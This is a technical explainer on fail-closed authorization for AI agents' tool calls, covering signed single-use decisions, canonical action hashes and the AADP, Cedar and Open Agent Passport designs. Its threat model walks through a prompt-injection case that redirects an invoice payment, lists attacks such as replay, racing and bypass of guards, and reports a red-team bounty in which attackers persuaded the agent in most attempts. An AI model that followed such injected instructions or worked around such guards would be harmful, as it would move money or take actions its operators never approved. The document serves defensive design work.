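# Fail-Closed Authorization for AI Agent Actions: Signed Decisions, Single Use and Guards That Cannot Be Bypassed

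## Agents, side effects and the two halves of an authorization check

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses what to do next and acts by calling tools, which are functions that query a database, run a shell command, send an email or move money. The model writes the function's name and arguments, and the surrounding software makes the call. Some calls only fetch information. Others have a side effect, meaning they change something outside the agent, such as by making a payment, deleting a record or sending a customer a message. Authorization means deciding which calls may go ahead. In a fail-closed design, no call with a side effect goes ahead until a check has succeeded, and a check that fails, breaks down or returns an unclear answer counts as a refusal.

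Most designs that apply this idea to agents date from 2026, though the principles behind them are about fifty years old. The designs come as preprints, small open-source projects and individual Internet-Drafts, which are working documents that anyone may submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) and that it does not endorse.

A company whose agent handles supplier invoices might want to let it pay one invoice of $500, to one supplier, once, within the next 60 seconds. The company does not want to allow a payment of $501, a payment to a different bank account, a second payment of the same invoice after a network error, or the right payment an hour late.

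### What a credential leaves out

The usual way to let a program use a payment service is to give it a credential. An API key is a long secret string, and the service accepts any request that carries it. OAuth 2.0, the common standard for letting an application act on someone's behalf, gives finer control because the application receives a token limited to named permissions, called scopes. The agent's token might carry a scope for creating payments but none for changing account settings. In ordinary use, neither kind of credential restricts the agent to a single $500 payment to the supplier.

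Now suppose an attacker emails the company an invoice and uses white text on a white background to tell the agent that the supplier's bank details have changed and that the total is $5,000. This is prompt injection, which means steering an agent with instructions hidden in content it reads. If the agent complies, it calls the payment service with its own key, from its own server. The key is valid and its scope is sufficient, so the service pays without anyone having stolen a credential. Art Gilliland, chief executive of Delinea, a security vendor that sells a product for this problem, calls this "authorized access doing unauthorized things" in Biometric Update's *Runtime authorization becomes the next layer of AI agent security*. The same article gives the example of an agent that needs to look something up in a production database but does not need to delete its records or export everything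 in it.

In *Before the Tool Call*, a preprint from the vendor APort Technologies, Uchibeke (2026) counts OAuth among the identity standards, which establish who an agent is but not which individual calls it may make. One of the preprint's examples is a flaw in Azure's server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used protocol through which agents reach tools. The attacker held a valid credential, and no policy governed what came after login. Fatmi (2026) similarly writes in *Faramesh*, another developer's preprint, that identity and access management determines who may act but not whether a particular action should run.

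Narrower credentials close part of the gap. Uchibeke's Open Agent Passport gives each agent a signed credential that lists its capabilities and their limits. The sample passport in the preprint allows payments of up to $5,000 each and $25,000 a day, which would stop some thefts. Under those two limits alone, though, an agent could pay the same $500 invoice fifty times before reaching the daily cap, and could send the money to anyone. The company in the example instead needs a statement about one action that specifies its arguments, deadline and number of uses.

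### Decision point and enforcement point

Producing such a statement and enforcing it are separate jobs. The decision point (policy decision point, or PDP) evaluates a proposed action against policy and returns allow or deny. The enforcement point (policy enforcement point, or PEP), also called a guard, sits directly before the side effect and lets it happen only after a successful check. Separating the two lets a company keep and change its rules in one place, even if it has dozens of guards, one in front of each payment service, mail server and database. It also keeps the guards simple. However, because a guard acts on a decision made elsewhere, it needs a way to verify that the decision is genuine.

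The split predates AI agents by many years. *Authorization API 1.0* (Gazitt, Brossard and Tulshibagwale, 2025) cites two earlier documents for the definitions. One is OASIS's *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) Version 3.0* (2013), a standard language for access policies. In XACML, the enforcement point intercepts a user's request and queries the decision point, which evaluates the request against the policies (TechTarget, *XACML (Extensible Access Control Markup Language)*). The other is NIST's *Guide to ABAC Definition and Considerations*, written for US federal agencies. In attribute-based access control (ABAC), the decision depends on attributes of the requester, the object and the requested operation, and sometimes on conditions such as the time of day.

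The draft by Gazitt and colleagues defines a common interface between the two components, so that an enforcement point can query a decision point from another vendor without knowing how it works inside. It comes from AuthZEN, a working group of the OpenID Foundation, which publishes the OpenID Connect login standard. The enforcement point sends a subject, an action, a resource and, optionally, a context. For the invoice, the subject would be the agent, the action "pay" with a property for the amount, the resource the invoice, and the context the time. The simplest response is a single field, `decision`, which is either true or false, and false forbids the action. If the enforcement point sends several queries in one batch and the decision point runs into an error on one of them, the response to that query defaults to false.

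The API is no longer a draft. OpenID Foundation's *Authorization API 1.0 Final Specification Approved* (2026) reports that members approved it in January 2026, with 81 votes in favor, one against and 25 abstentions. A Final Specification undergoes no further revision, so the API is one of the few settled pieces in the field. The work that concerns agents most directly is less advanced. The OpenID Foundation's *AuthZEN Working Group* page lists a working draft of a binding that turns MCP messages into Authorization API requests, so that a gateway can authorize a tool call down to its individual parameters.

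A bare `true` is enough for a guard that asked the question itself, over a connection it trusts, and acts at once. It is not enough if the answer travels to the guard by way of the agent, or if the guard cannot reach the decision point at the moment of payment. For those cases the decision has to carry its own proof, and the path from wish to payment has five steps:

1. The agent proposes to pay $500 to the supplier for this invoice. No money has moved.
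2. The decision point evaluates the proposal against policy and answers allow or deny.
3. On an allow, it issues an authorization artifact, a signed, machine-checkable statement that this exact payment may happen once in the next 60 seconds.
4. The guard in front of the payment service verifies the signature, compares the artifact with the payment it is about to make, looks at the clock and looks up whether anyone has used the artifact before.
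5. Only if every check succeeds does the guard let the payment run, and its records then show the artifact as used.

Fatmi calls the last part of this path "artifact-only execution", in which the executor, the software that performs the action, refuses any request that arrives without an artifact bound to that same action. In Uchibeke's design, the guard is instead a hook inside the agent framework, the software that runs the agent. The hook blocks each tool call until the decision comes back, and the signature goes on the entry in the audit log. That entry is a receipt, which is evidence that a decision took place but doesn't permit anything. The action is held back only because the framework waits, so enforcement depends on the framework calling the hook every time. With artifacts, enforcement depends on the guard beside the payment service, and the artifact can pass through untrusted components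 on the way, including the agent, though any of them can keep a copy.

### Reference monitor, complete mediation and fail-safe defaults

*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the US Air Force, contains most of what these designs require of a guard. The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Its existing defenses kept outsiders out, but Anderson's panel worried about a malicious user with legitimate access, who could write programs to subvert the system from inside. An agent under prompt injection is in nearly the same position as that user.

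Anderson's answer was the reference monitor, the idea that the system checks every reference any user's program makes to another program, data or a device against a list of what that user may do. The hardware and software that implement this idea must be tamper-proof, always invoked, and small enough to analyze and test completely, because otherwise nobody can know that they meet the first two requirements.

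The report shows how a real system of the time failed. On the HIS 635 computer, a hardware register confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But the program had to call on the operating system, GCOS III, for input and output, and GCOS III ran mostly in a privileged state with that check suspended, so the system did not always invoke the mechanism. Even if GCOS III itself counted as the mechanism, it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to test completely. A language model fares worse by the same standard. It cannot serve as its own guard, because no one can test it exhaustively and the text it reads changes what it does.

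Anderson's list of permissions is a table with users and programs down the side, files and devices across the top, and entries such as READ or WRITE in the cells. These permissions are roughly as specific as OAuth scopes. The three requirements apply to agents with little change, but the table has to be replaced by something that can describe a single payment.

Three years later, Saltzer and Schroeder's tutorial *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* defined a capability in its glossary as an "unforgeable ticket" that proves its holder's right to an object. The authorization artifact descends from this ticket and adds an amount, a deadline and a limit on uses. The tutorial also pictures protection as a wall with a guarded door, where the guard checks that something the visitor holds matches something the guard knows.

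Two of the tutorial's eight design principles matter most here. One is complete mediation, which requires a check of authority on every access to every object, including during startup, recovery and maintenance, when checks tend to be looser. The tutorial warns designers to distrust any scheme that gains speed by reusing the result of an earlier check, because the authority may have changed since then. A signed artifact is a stored result of this kind. The 60-second limit in the example bounds how stale it can become but doesn't remove the problem.

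The principle of fail-safe defaults, which the tutorial credits to E. Glaser in 1965, is that access requires explicit permission and is otherwise denied. The argument is that this makes mistakes easier to notice. An error in a rule that grants permission tends to keep out someone who should get in, and that person complains, whereas an error in a rule that excludes people tends to let someone in without anybody noticing. Fail-closed behavior extends this reasoning from faulty rules to faulty components, such as a decision point that does not respond.

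### Hashes, signatures, authentication codes and nonces

A cryptographic hash function turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 256 bits. The same input always gives the same output, changing one digit gives an output that looks unrelated, and no one knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same output. A hash can therefore stand in for a payment instruction. The guard hashes the payment it receives and compares the result with the value in the artifact.

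A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The decision point keeps a private key *sk* and computes a signature *s* = Sign(*sk*, *m*) over a message *m*. Anyone with the matching public key *pk* can run Verify(*pk*, *m*, *s*), which in practice succeeds only if the holder of *sk* signed exactly that message. The guard needs only the public key, so a thief who copies it still cannot issue artifacts. Uchibeke's passports are signed with Ed25519, a widely used signature scheme.

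A message authentication code (MAC) does a similar job with one shared secret *k*. The sender attaches *t* = MAC(*k*, *m*) to the message *m*, and the receiver recomputes *t* with the same *k* and compares the two. MACs are short and fast to compute, but anyone who can verify a MAC can also create one. If ten guards share a key, an intruder who breaks into any one of them can forge authorizations for the other nine.

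A nonce is a value that the issuer uses only once, typically a long random number. It distinguishes the artifacts for two identical $500 payments, and a guard that records the nonces it has accepted can recognize when one is presented again. The guard must keep this record because a copied artifact is identical to the original, so its signature verifies every time.

### The threat model

A threat model states what an attacker can do and what the defender assumes. The attacker may control what the agent reads, including web pages, emails, invoices and the output of other tools. The attacker may also control what the agent proposes, so the design treats the agent as an opponent that can ask for anything, in any wording, any number of times. Finally, the attacker may copy, delay and alter artifacts, and present them again to the intended guard or a different one.

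Uchibeke's live test suggests that it is reasonable to assume the attacker fully controls the proposals, even though developers train their models to resist manipulation. In 1,151 sessions, participants competing for a $5,000 bounty tried to talk an agent into forbidden actions. Under a permissive policy, they persuaded the model 74.6% of the time. Under a restrictive policy, a comparable group failed in all 879 attempts, but that result comes from a vendor testing its own product and depends on what the policy happened to forbid. The 74.6% rate is more relevant to the assumption because it shows that this model's own judgment was a weak barrier against those attackers. Stronger models may do better, but a guard should not depend on the model resisting manipulation, because its purpose is to block forbidden actions when the model fails to resist.

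On the other side, the defender trusts four things:

- the signing keys, because whoever holds one can authorize any payment;
- the policy, because a wrong rule yields a perfectly valid artifact for a wrong payment;
- the stored state, such as the record of used artifacts, because an attacker who can restore yesterday's copy can spend today's artifact again;
- the enforcement point, because a guard under the attacker's control needs no artifact at all.

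Uchibeke similarly assumes that the framework calls the hook, the policy engine behaves deterministically, and the signing keys stay secret. These assumptions don't cover stored state, although the daily cap in the sample passport cannot work without a running total.

Both preprints also leave out whether an action is wise. If a fraudster invoices the company for $500 in the name of a real supplier, and the request meets every policy condition, the decision point will sign an approval and the guard will pay the invoice. Fatmi puts correctness of intent outside Faramesh's scope, and Uchibeke excludes harmful actions that an agent is authorized to take.

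Within those limits, the model gives rise to these attacks on the $500 payment:

- Substitution: get approval for $500 to the supplier, then execute a different amount or payee.
- Ambiguity: word the proposal so that the decision point and the payment service understand different payments.
- Forgery: write an artifact without the key, or edit the amount in a genuine one.
- Replay: present a used artifact again.
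- Racing: present one artifact to two guards at the same instant, before either has recorded its use.
- Semantic replay: ask for a fresh artifact for an invoice that the agent has already paid.
- Delay: hold an artifact until it has expired or the company has withdrawn its permission, then present it.
- Redirection: take an artifact meant for one guard to another that might accept it.
- Induced failure: overload the decision point or the record of used artifacts, in the hope that the guard lets payments through.
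- Bypass: reach the payment service by a path on which no guard stands.

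## Describing the action exactly

A signed decision protects the $500 payment only as far as it describes that payment. The substitution and ambiguity attacks listed above both exploit a loose description. Most of the designs therefore build an action object, a structured record of the proposed call. The signed artifact includes the hash of this object, called the action hash, and the guard recomputes it before letting the payment run.

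### What the action object has to contain

*The Canonical Action Identifier (CAID)* (Schrock, 2026), an individual Internet-Draft from the company EMILIA Protocol, gives a simple example of a bad description. A hash of `{"action": "wire"}` is cryptographically sound, but it fixes no amount, currency or beneficiary, so an artifact that carries it would fit any wire transfer. Schrock calls the missing details material fields. A companion draft, *The Action Evidence Boundary for Consequential Agent Effects* (2026), defines a material field as one that can alter the consequence of the action if it is changed.

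Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-Use Tokens*, present CapLease, an experimental layer that limits how often an agent can use one approval. They define the identity of an action *c*, proposed in a trusted context *γ*, as

σ(*c*, *γ*) = (*P*ᵤ, *h*_c, *h*_a, *R*)

where *P*ᵤ is the principal (the person or organization the agent acts for), *h*_c binds the operation, *h*_a binds the complete arguments and *R* is the target resource. Each part rules out a different confusion in the invoice example:

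| Left out of the hash | Two calls that would then share one authorization |
|---|---|
| Principal | Paying for the company, and paying for a sister company that uses the same agent |
| Tool | Creating a payment, and canceling one with the same arguments |
| One argument, such as the account | Paying the supplier, and paying the attacker |
| Target resource | Paying this invoice, and paying next month's invoice for the same sum |
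| Target service | Paying through one provider, and paying through another that has a tool of the same name |

Schrock makes the target service a required field for the reason in the last row. This applies even if a company currently uses only one provider, because the identifier may still exist after that changes.

Hashing only the arguments that matter requires identifying them correctly, which is hard to do automatically. *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) calls an argument authority-bearing if changing it can change the principal, recipient, resource or execution authority of a call. In an email tool, the recipient and the attachment are authority-bearing, while the subject and body are content. In the paper's main experiments, a table supplied with the tools declares these roles. In a test on 150 arguments from six third-party connectors, inferring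 the roles from argument names and context instead missed 25.9% of the authority-bearing arguments. An action hash built on that inference would leave about a quarter of them free to change. Hashing every argument avoids this problem, but then even correcting a typo in a payment memo requires a new authorization.

The description of an action should cover every argument, including those the agent didn't supply. For example, if the agent omits the currency and the framework fills in US dollars, the payment service still receives a currency. Schrock's generic type for tool calls therefore hashes the complete arguments as the tool receives them, including any defaults the framework has applied.

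Some facts belong outside the action's identity. Xu and colleagues keep the executor, session, task and versions of the policy and tool schema in a separate record, because these facts restrict who may use an authorization and where, without changing the action's effect. If the session number were part of σ, restarting the agent would turn the same invoice payment into a new action, so its uses would be counted separately.

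An identifier can also have the narrower purpose of linking the records of one action across different systems. *Action Reference* (Etcheverry and Ives, 2026) describes such an identifier, which hashes only four fields: the agent, a label for the type of action, a scope and a timestamp in milliseconds. Separate digests cover the arguments. Payments of $500 and $5,000 by the same agent would share an identifier if their label, scope and timestamp matched, so a guard that checked only this identifier would not detect a change in the amount.

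### From action object to action hash

Suppose the agent's framework produces this action object in JSON, the text format of names and values that most tool calls use:

```json
{
  "tool": "payment.create",
  "principal": "company:acme",
  "target": {"system": "https://pay.example", "resource": "invoice/1093"},
  "args": {"amount": "500.00", "currency": "USD", "account": "DE-4471"}
}
```

JSON attaches no meaning to the order of named fields or to the spaces between them. SHA-256 works on bytes, though, and another program could write the same object with `args` first and get an unrelated hash. Serialization, the step that turns the object into bytes, must therefore have one fixed result. The usual choice is the JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS), which Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman, in *RFC 8785*, published in 2020 as an informational document outside the IETF standards track. For the payment,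 the steps are:

1. Parse the JSON and refuse it if any object contains the same field name twice.
2. Sort the field names of every object, including nested ones. The elements of a list keep their order, because order can matter there.
3. Write out strings, numbers and the values `true`, `false` and `null` in the one form that the JavaScript standard prescribes, with no spaces between the parts.
4. Encode the result as UTF-8, the common byte encoding for text.
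5. Compute SHA-256 over those bytes.

After step 3 the payment reads as follows, on a single line that is broken here to fit:

```text
{"args":{"account":"DE-4471","amount":"500.00","currency":"USD"},
"principal":"company:acme","target":{"resource":"invoice/1093",
"system":"https://pay.example"},"tool":"payment.create"}
```

If an agent writes the currency before the amount, or puts the tool name last, sorting produces the same line and so the same hash. If an attacker changes the account to DE-4472, one byte of the line differs and the hash no longer matches the one in the artifact. Schrock publishes a hash that implementers can check their code against. For a call that pays $4,000 to a vendor, the hash in a compact text encoding is `FdawgFwgN5tAtiZa-SCkVDrV3dS9w1yeXVQaDaZLQQQ`.

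The hash also covers field names. Schrock reports that two adapters from the same software project produced different hashes for the same tool call because they stored its arguments under different names and one also added a routing hint derived from the arguments. His tool-call type now requires the name `args` and forbids the hint.

Duplicate names must not be allowed because parsers handle them differently. Given `"amount":"500.00"` followed by `"amount":"5000.00"`, one parser may keep the first value and another the last, so the decision point could approve $500 while the payment service reads $5,000.

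Numbers cause a subtler problem. JCS treats every JSON number as a 64-bit floating-point value, which represents whole numbers exactly only up to about 9 quadrillion (2⁵³). Above that, different integers can be read as the same value. For example, 9007199254740993 is read as 9007199254740992. If these were bank account numbers and the payment service read every digit, payments to two different accounts would have the same hash. Rundgren and colleagues tell implementers to encode larger integers as strings, and use a payment of 26000.33 to explain why amounts of money should also be strings. Schrock goes further and rejects fractional numbers anywhere in an action object.

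A bank account number is also sensitive, and action objects tend to end up in logs. *Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026) allows the object to hold a salted hash of such a value, which is a hash of the value combined with random data called a salt. Without the salt, anyone who saw the log could hash likely account numbers until one matched. The system that makes the payment must be able to recompute the salted hash to check that the account is the approved one.

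It also matters who builds the object, because an agent compromised by prompt injection could send the guard the hash of the approved payment along with instructions for a different payment. Schrock's Action Evidence Boundary therefore has the enforcement point build the object from facts it controls, such as the request it is about to send to the bank. The enforcement point must refuse to proceed if it cannot determine every material field.

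### One effect under several descriptions

JCS standardizes how a JSON object is written, but does not determine whether two objects mean the same thing. The advice to carry money as strings makes this problem more visible. The JSON numbers 500 and 500.00 both become `500`, but the strings "500" and "500.00" stay unchanged and produce different hashes, although the bank transfers the same sum. Both strings pass Schrock's format check for amounts.

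Text has the same difficulty. Unicode can encode the letter "é" as one character or as an "e" followed by a combining accent, and JCS deliberately keeps the two encodings distinct. Etcheverry and Ives found that a single instant could be written in several valid ways, so they had to prescribe one, with exactly three decimal digits for the seconds and a final Z. An agent may also refer to the supplier's account by an alias such as "main supplier account", or call a tool indirectly by passing its name and arguments to a general-purpose tool.

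A canonical form thus has to meet two requirements. Calls with the same effect should get the same hash, and calls with different effects must get different hashes. Breaking the second requirement is worse, because a single approval then also covers an action that nobody approved. Breaking the first often leads only to an unnecessary refusal, because the call's hash does not match the approved one. But if the system also uses the hash to recognize payments it has already made, it treats "500" as a new request after "500.00" and pays the supplier twice.

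No general rule can meet both requirements, because whether a difference matters depends on the tool. For example, letter case does not matter in the domain part of an email address but does in many file names. Xu and colleagues therefore use tool-specific canonical forms and note that deterministic serialization alone does not provide them. For the payment tool, such a form might write US dollars with two decimals, replace every alias with the account number it currently stands for, and fill in omitted defaults. Replacing the alias also improves security, because if the hash covered only the alias, anyone able to repoint it could redirect the money without changing the hash.

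In Faramesh, Fatmi's design, the decision point evaluates such a form, called the Canonical Action Representation, instead of the agent's raw proposal. The software parses the proposal, discards explanations and other material that doesn't affect execution, applies the normalization rules and hashes the result. The form has seven fields: actor, target, operation, resource, parameters, context and "blast radius", a label for how far the effects reach.

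Fatmi's main example starts with the sentence "Deploy the payments service to production" and two differently worded tool calls, one of which uses "release" for "deploy" and names the service in a field called `target`. All three become the operation `deploy` on the resource `payments`, with the environment set to `production`, and share one hash. The example also shows that designing a canonical form takes much judgment. The form here omits the software version, so an approval for the build that the team tested on Monday would also match Tuesday's untested build. In another of Fatmi's examples, three email calls share a hash although one has an extra space at the end of the message body. Ignoring that space is harmless in an email but could be wrong in a password. Fatmi's prototype produced a single hash in a determinism test of size 10,000, which is evidence that equivalent proposals get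 the same hash but not that different proposals get different hashes.

*AIRGuard* (2026) normalizes tool calls so that one policy can cover tools with different names in different frameworks. It maps each call to a capability from a fixed vocabulary, a target, an expected effect and the resource that most directly led the agent to propose the action, such as a web page. This suits a rule such as "no payments prompted by an email", but an authorization for one payment still needs the exact arguments.

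A fail-closed system refuses any call that has no clear canonical form. Xu and colleagues reject ambiguous calls rather than assign them an uncertain identity. Schrock specifies a fixed set of reasons for refusal, including an unknown action type, a missing material field and an unsupported number. An object that fails any of the checks gets no identifier. To compare descriptions in two formats, he requires an explicit mapping between their fields that the party relying on the comparison has chosen in advance. The result can be "equivalent", "not equivalent" or "indeterminate", and software must never treat "indeterminate" as a match. Schrock concedes that his algorithm cannot prove that whoever wrote a mapping recognized every field that matters. Fatmi's form and CapLease's also depend on a person's judgment about which fields matter.

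### How well canonical forms work in tests

Xu and colleagues tested their canonical forms on held-out pairs of calls to 27 high-risk tools. The two calls had the same effect in 324 pairs and different effects in another 324. Tool-specific canonicalization reduced the share of same-effect pairs that were not recognized as equivalent from 13.9% (about 45 pairs) to 0.9% (three pairs). The two calls received different canonical forms in all 324 pairs with different effects.

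The improvement is large, but an attacker who steers the agent can keep trying new wordings until the canonical form fails to recognize one, so the remaining 0.9% is not the chance that an attack succeeds. The absence of collisions is also limited evidence. Even for a random sample, zero out of 324 is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of just under 1%, and an attacker would look for the exceptional pair. The researchers also tested their own system, and the work is a preprint.

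Their other test concerned how the system determines what a tool does. They took 74 tool schemas from AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark for prompt injection. A schema describes a tool's name, purpose and arguments. They classed 27 of the tools as high-risk and 47 as benign, and made six variants of each schema. One variant put the tool inside a generic wrapper, so the outer name no longer showed what the call did. Another, called the annotation downgrade, labeled the tool as less dangerous than it was.

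Using authenticated contracts, which are tool descriptions that can be checked for tampering, the system rejected all 27 wrapped high-risk tools and all 27 downgraded ones, while all 47 wrapped benign tools remained usable. Simpler strategies failed on the same variants. Judging a tool by its name alone or inferring its nature from the schema text let through all 27 high-risk wrappers, and trusting unsigned labels let through all 27 downgraded tools. These results are strong evidence against guessing from names and descriptions, although they cover only one benchmark's tools and two disguises. Authentication also shows only that nobody has altered a contract since its author wrote it, so a contract that was wrong from the start still passes the check.

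### Free text, shell commands and code

A payment has a few fields with known meanings, but many agents also have a tool that runs shell commands or any program the model writes. The argument to such a tool is itself a program, and computer scientists have proved that no algorithm can decide in every case whether two programs do the same thing. For example, `rm -r build` and `find build -delete` both delete the folder `build` and everything in it, but hashing their text gives unrelated values. A designer can add rules for known equivalents, but an attacker can always write another that the rules don't cover.

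The opposite error, in which an action's description stays the same but its effect changes, is easier to overlook. The command `./deploy.sh` runs whatever the file `deploy.sh` contains at that moment, so rewriting the file changes neither the command's text nor the hash of that text. The same command can also act differently in another folder or under other environment settings. A database instruction to delete all paid invoices removes different records on Friday than it would have on Monday. To specify the effect as well as the wording, the action object would have to include hashes of the files a command runs, the folder, the relevant settings and sometimes the state of the data. Listing all of these is hard even for a cooperative programmer.

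When a system cannot describe an action exactly, it can restrict the kinds of instruction it allows. *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation* does this for database queries by applying rules to the query's syntax tree, the structure a parser extracts from its text. For example, a rule could permit queries that read from one named table and refuse any that delete. Such a rule applies to every query of a given kind, so it cannot limit approval to one exact action, used once.

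For consequential work, a company can also replace the agent's shell with narrow tools, such as one that deploys a named build to a named environment. Each argument then has a meaning that someone can write down and normalize. The agent loses flexibility, which is much of the reason for giving it a shell.

An authorization to send an email can cover the exact bytes of the message, so any change to them will cause a refusal. But if the agent rephrases a reminder it has already sent, the new text has a new hash, and the customer may get the same reminder twice. Recognizing the repetition would require a judgment about meaning, probably by another language model, which would bring an untestable component back into the guard. It is safer to limit the number of messages to one recipient about one invoice, whatever their wording, although this will sometimes block a second message that the company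 wanted to send.

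## How the decision is made

The decision depends on an exact description of the $500 payment, the rules in force, what the agent has already spent and whether someone has ordered all agents to stop. *The Agent Action Decision Protocol (AADP)* (Saha, 2026) specifies how a decision point should combine these inputs and what the enforcement point must do with the answer. AADP is an individual Internet-Draft by an independent author and has one reference implementation, onedoor.

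### One evaluation of the $500 payment

Suppose the company lets its agent pay approved suppliers up to $1,000 at a time and $2,000 a day, and the agent has already paid out $1,200 today. The evaluation needs these inputs:

- the action object, with the amount, account and invoice;
- the current version of the policy;
- the state, which includes the $1,200 already spent, the number of recent payments, any approvals that people have given, and the setting of the kill switch, a control that stops every governed action at once;
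- the time.

A decision point that follows the draft would go through roughly these steps:

1. Check the kill switch. If someone has engaged it, deny. This comes before the policy lookup so that no policy entry can override the stop.
2. Look for a policy on this type of action. If there is none, deny.
3. Compare the arguments with their limits. The supplier is on the approved list and $500 is below $1,000, so the evaluation continues.
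4. Check whether the policy requires a person's approval. If so, escalate. Because the limits come first, nobody has to consider a payment that the policy forbids anyway.
5. Check the budget. $1,200 plus $500 is $1,700, which is within $2,000, so set $500 aside.
6. Write the decision to durable storage, and only then return it.

The decision point answers allow, deny or escalate, which AADP calls `permit`, `deny` and `propose`, and gives one machine-readable reason, such as `budget_exhausted`. If it can't parse a request, it must answer `deny` with the reason `malformed`. If it returned a software error instead, each guard would have to interpret that error.

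That rule is safe but can block legitimate payments. The draft requires amounts as strings, but onedoor currently refuses strings when it checks an argument against a numeric limit, so it refuses the €40.00 payment in the draft's own sample request.

AADP also escalates an action that the company has set to run automatically if no means of reversing it is registered. Saha advises against counting a payment as reversible when getting the money back depends on an outside party, so the $500 payment would need a person's approval under this rule. The company could avoid that by placing the payment in a separate class of actions that may run automatically within a budget. The abstract's claim that no irreversible action ever runs autonomously is broader than the draft's detailed rules.

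### Why the same inputs should give the same answer

A decision procedure is deterministic if the same inputs always produce the same answer. In AADP, the inputs include the request, the policy, the state and the time. The first version of the draft left out the state and the time, but a deterministic procedure can give different answers to the same request when these change. For example, a payment that is within the budget at noon may exceed it at one o'clock.

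Because decisions are deterministic, the company can test a policy before using it. If a $1,001 payment is refused in the test, the same payment will be refused in production whenever the other inputs match.

It also lets an auditor check whether a past approval was correct by running last week's request through last week's policy, provided the company kept both. Saha therefore requires the decision point to keep every policy version it has used and to name the version in each record. Otherwise an operator could raise the payment limit, make a large payment and restore the limit, and the records would show nothing unusual. The records must also include the state, because the auditor can't reproduce a budget decision without knowing how much the agent had spent.

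Finally, a deterministic procedure that refuses a request will keep refusing it until the policy, the state or the time changes, so an attacker gains nothing by simply resubmitting it. If a procedure instead wrongly approved a given payment 1% of the time, independently on each attempt, an attacker who submitted it 100 times would have about a 63% chance of at least one approval.

The attacker can still reword the request, so it matters which parts of it can affect the decision. An AADP request contains a `rationale`, usually written by the model, such as "user asked to settle invoice 8841". The decision point stores the rationale as evidence but must not use it in the decision, because, as Saha writes, "the initiator must gain nothing by saying the right words".

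### How Cedar combines policies

A company usually has many rules, and some will conflict. Cedar, a policy language that Amazon Web Services (AWS) developed, has a fixed way of combining them. AWS applies the language to agents' tool calls in its AgentCore service, as AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* explains. A Cedar request names a principal, an action and a resource, and adds a context that can hold details such as the amount. For the invoice agent, two policies might read as follows, with amounts in cents:

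```text
permit (principal == Agent::"invoices", action == Action::"pay", resource)
when { context.cents <= 100000 };

forbid (principal, action == Action::"pay", resource)
when { context.spentToday + context.cents > 200000 };
```

The answer is Allow if at least one `permit` policy applies to the request and no `forbid` policy does. Otherwise, it is Deny. Denying by default is the principle of fail-safe defaults from Saltzer and Schroeder's tutorial. Because a `forbid` overrides any `permit`, a security officer who writes the $2,000 rule can rely on it even if a colleague later adds a broad `permit`. The order of the policies does not affect the answer. AWS reports having proved all three properties with automated reasoning.

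A fail-closed design needs to account for the fact that Cedar skips any policy whose evaluation produces an error. If the software that prepares the request leaves out `spentToday`, Cedar can't evaluate the `forbid` policy above and skips it. The `permit` policy still applies, so Cedar returns Allow even if the agent has already spent the whole $2,000.

Cedar's designers decided against denying a request whenever a policy produces an error, because one faulty policy added to a hundred good ones could then block every request. Cedar's response lists the policies that failed, so a fail-closed guard has to check that list and refuse the request if it isn't empty. The company could instead put the daily limit in the condition of the `permit` policy, so that an error stops that policy from allowing the payment. However, another `permit` policy could then allow the payment without checking the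 limit.

### Ten payments of $500

The `spentToday` value matters because a per-payment limit checks each payment separately. Ten $500 payments would each pass a $1,000 limit but total $5,000. A daily budget of $2,000 stops the agent after the fourth payment. In AADP, tools with different names can share one budget, so an agent can't get around it by switching payment tools.

A budget needs a running total, and the total can be wrong if two requests arrive together. Suppose the agent has spent $1,500 and two copies of it each propose a $500 payment. Both evaluations start from $1,500 and allow the payment because $2,000 is within the limit. The company has now spent $2,500. Cedar alone can't prevent this, because its policies work only with the numbers in the request.

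The remedy is to reserve the money at the moment of the decision. Let *B* be the total already spent or reserved, *L* the limit and *a* the new amount. The decision point performs the following as one atomic step, meaning that no other request can read or change *B* partway through:

if *B* + *a* ≤ *L*, set *B* to *B* + *a* and allow; otherwise deny.

Whichever request comes first raises *B* to $2,000, and the other gets a refusal.

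One payment may also draw on several budgets, such as the daily total and a monthly limit for the supplier. If the decision point charged the daily budget first and then found the monthly one exhausted, the daily budget would lose $500 to a payment that never happened. Saha therefore requires the decision point to check every budget before reserving from any. A company that runs two copies of the decision point for reliability could also overspend, because two separate counters could each allow $2,000. The copies must behave as one for budgets, approvals and the kill switch.

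### Deciding, acting and reporting

A reservation has to end whether the payment succeeds, fails or never starts, so AADP uses two separate exchanges. In the first, called decide, the enforcement point sends the proposed action, and the decision point evaluates it, reserves the budget, records its decision and returns a permit. The enforcement point then makes the payment. In the second, called report, it sends back exactly one outcome: `success`, `failure`, `timeout` or `not_attempted`. Saha doesn't allow implementers to merge the exchanges into one call, because the decision point would then have to hold its state open during a payment it doesn't control. In this version of the draft, the permit is an unsigned identifier that is valid only over a secure connection between two components that trust each other.

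An agent could abuse this arrangement by requesting permits and never using them. Each unused permit keeps its reservation, so the budget runs out although no money has moved, and the payment service has no record of a problem. AADP therefore sets a reporting deadline. If it passes without a report, the decision point must void the permit, release the reservation and record that it did so. This causes a smaller error if the enforcement point made the payment but crashed before reporting it, because the release returns $500 to the budget even though the company has spent that money.

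The deadline is an example of an obligation, a condition attached to an allow that the enforcement point must meet for the permission to be valid. Saha took the idea from XACML and defines four types:

| Obligation | What it would require for the $500 payment |
|---|---|
| `report_result` | Send exactly one report on the outcome |
| `execute_within` | Pay before the deadline or not at all |
| `undo_available_until` | Keep what is needed to reverse the payment until a given time |
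| `isolate` | Run the action in an isolated environment of a stated kind |

Obligations let a policy depend on abilities that only the enforcement point has. However, an older guard might ignore an obligation it doesn't recognize and let the action proceed. AADP requires such a guard to refuse the action and report `not_attempted`, naming the obligation it couldn't meet.

### The Open Agent Passport and its live test

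Uchibeke defines the decision in the Open Agent Passport as a function:

authorize(*T*, *P*, Π) → (*D*, *L*)

Here *T* is the tool call, *P* the agent's passport, Π the set of policy rules, *D* the decision (`ALLOW`, `DENY` or `ESCALATE`) and *L* a signed log entry. The function must have five properties:

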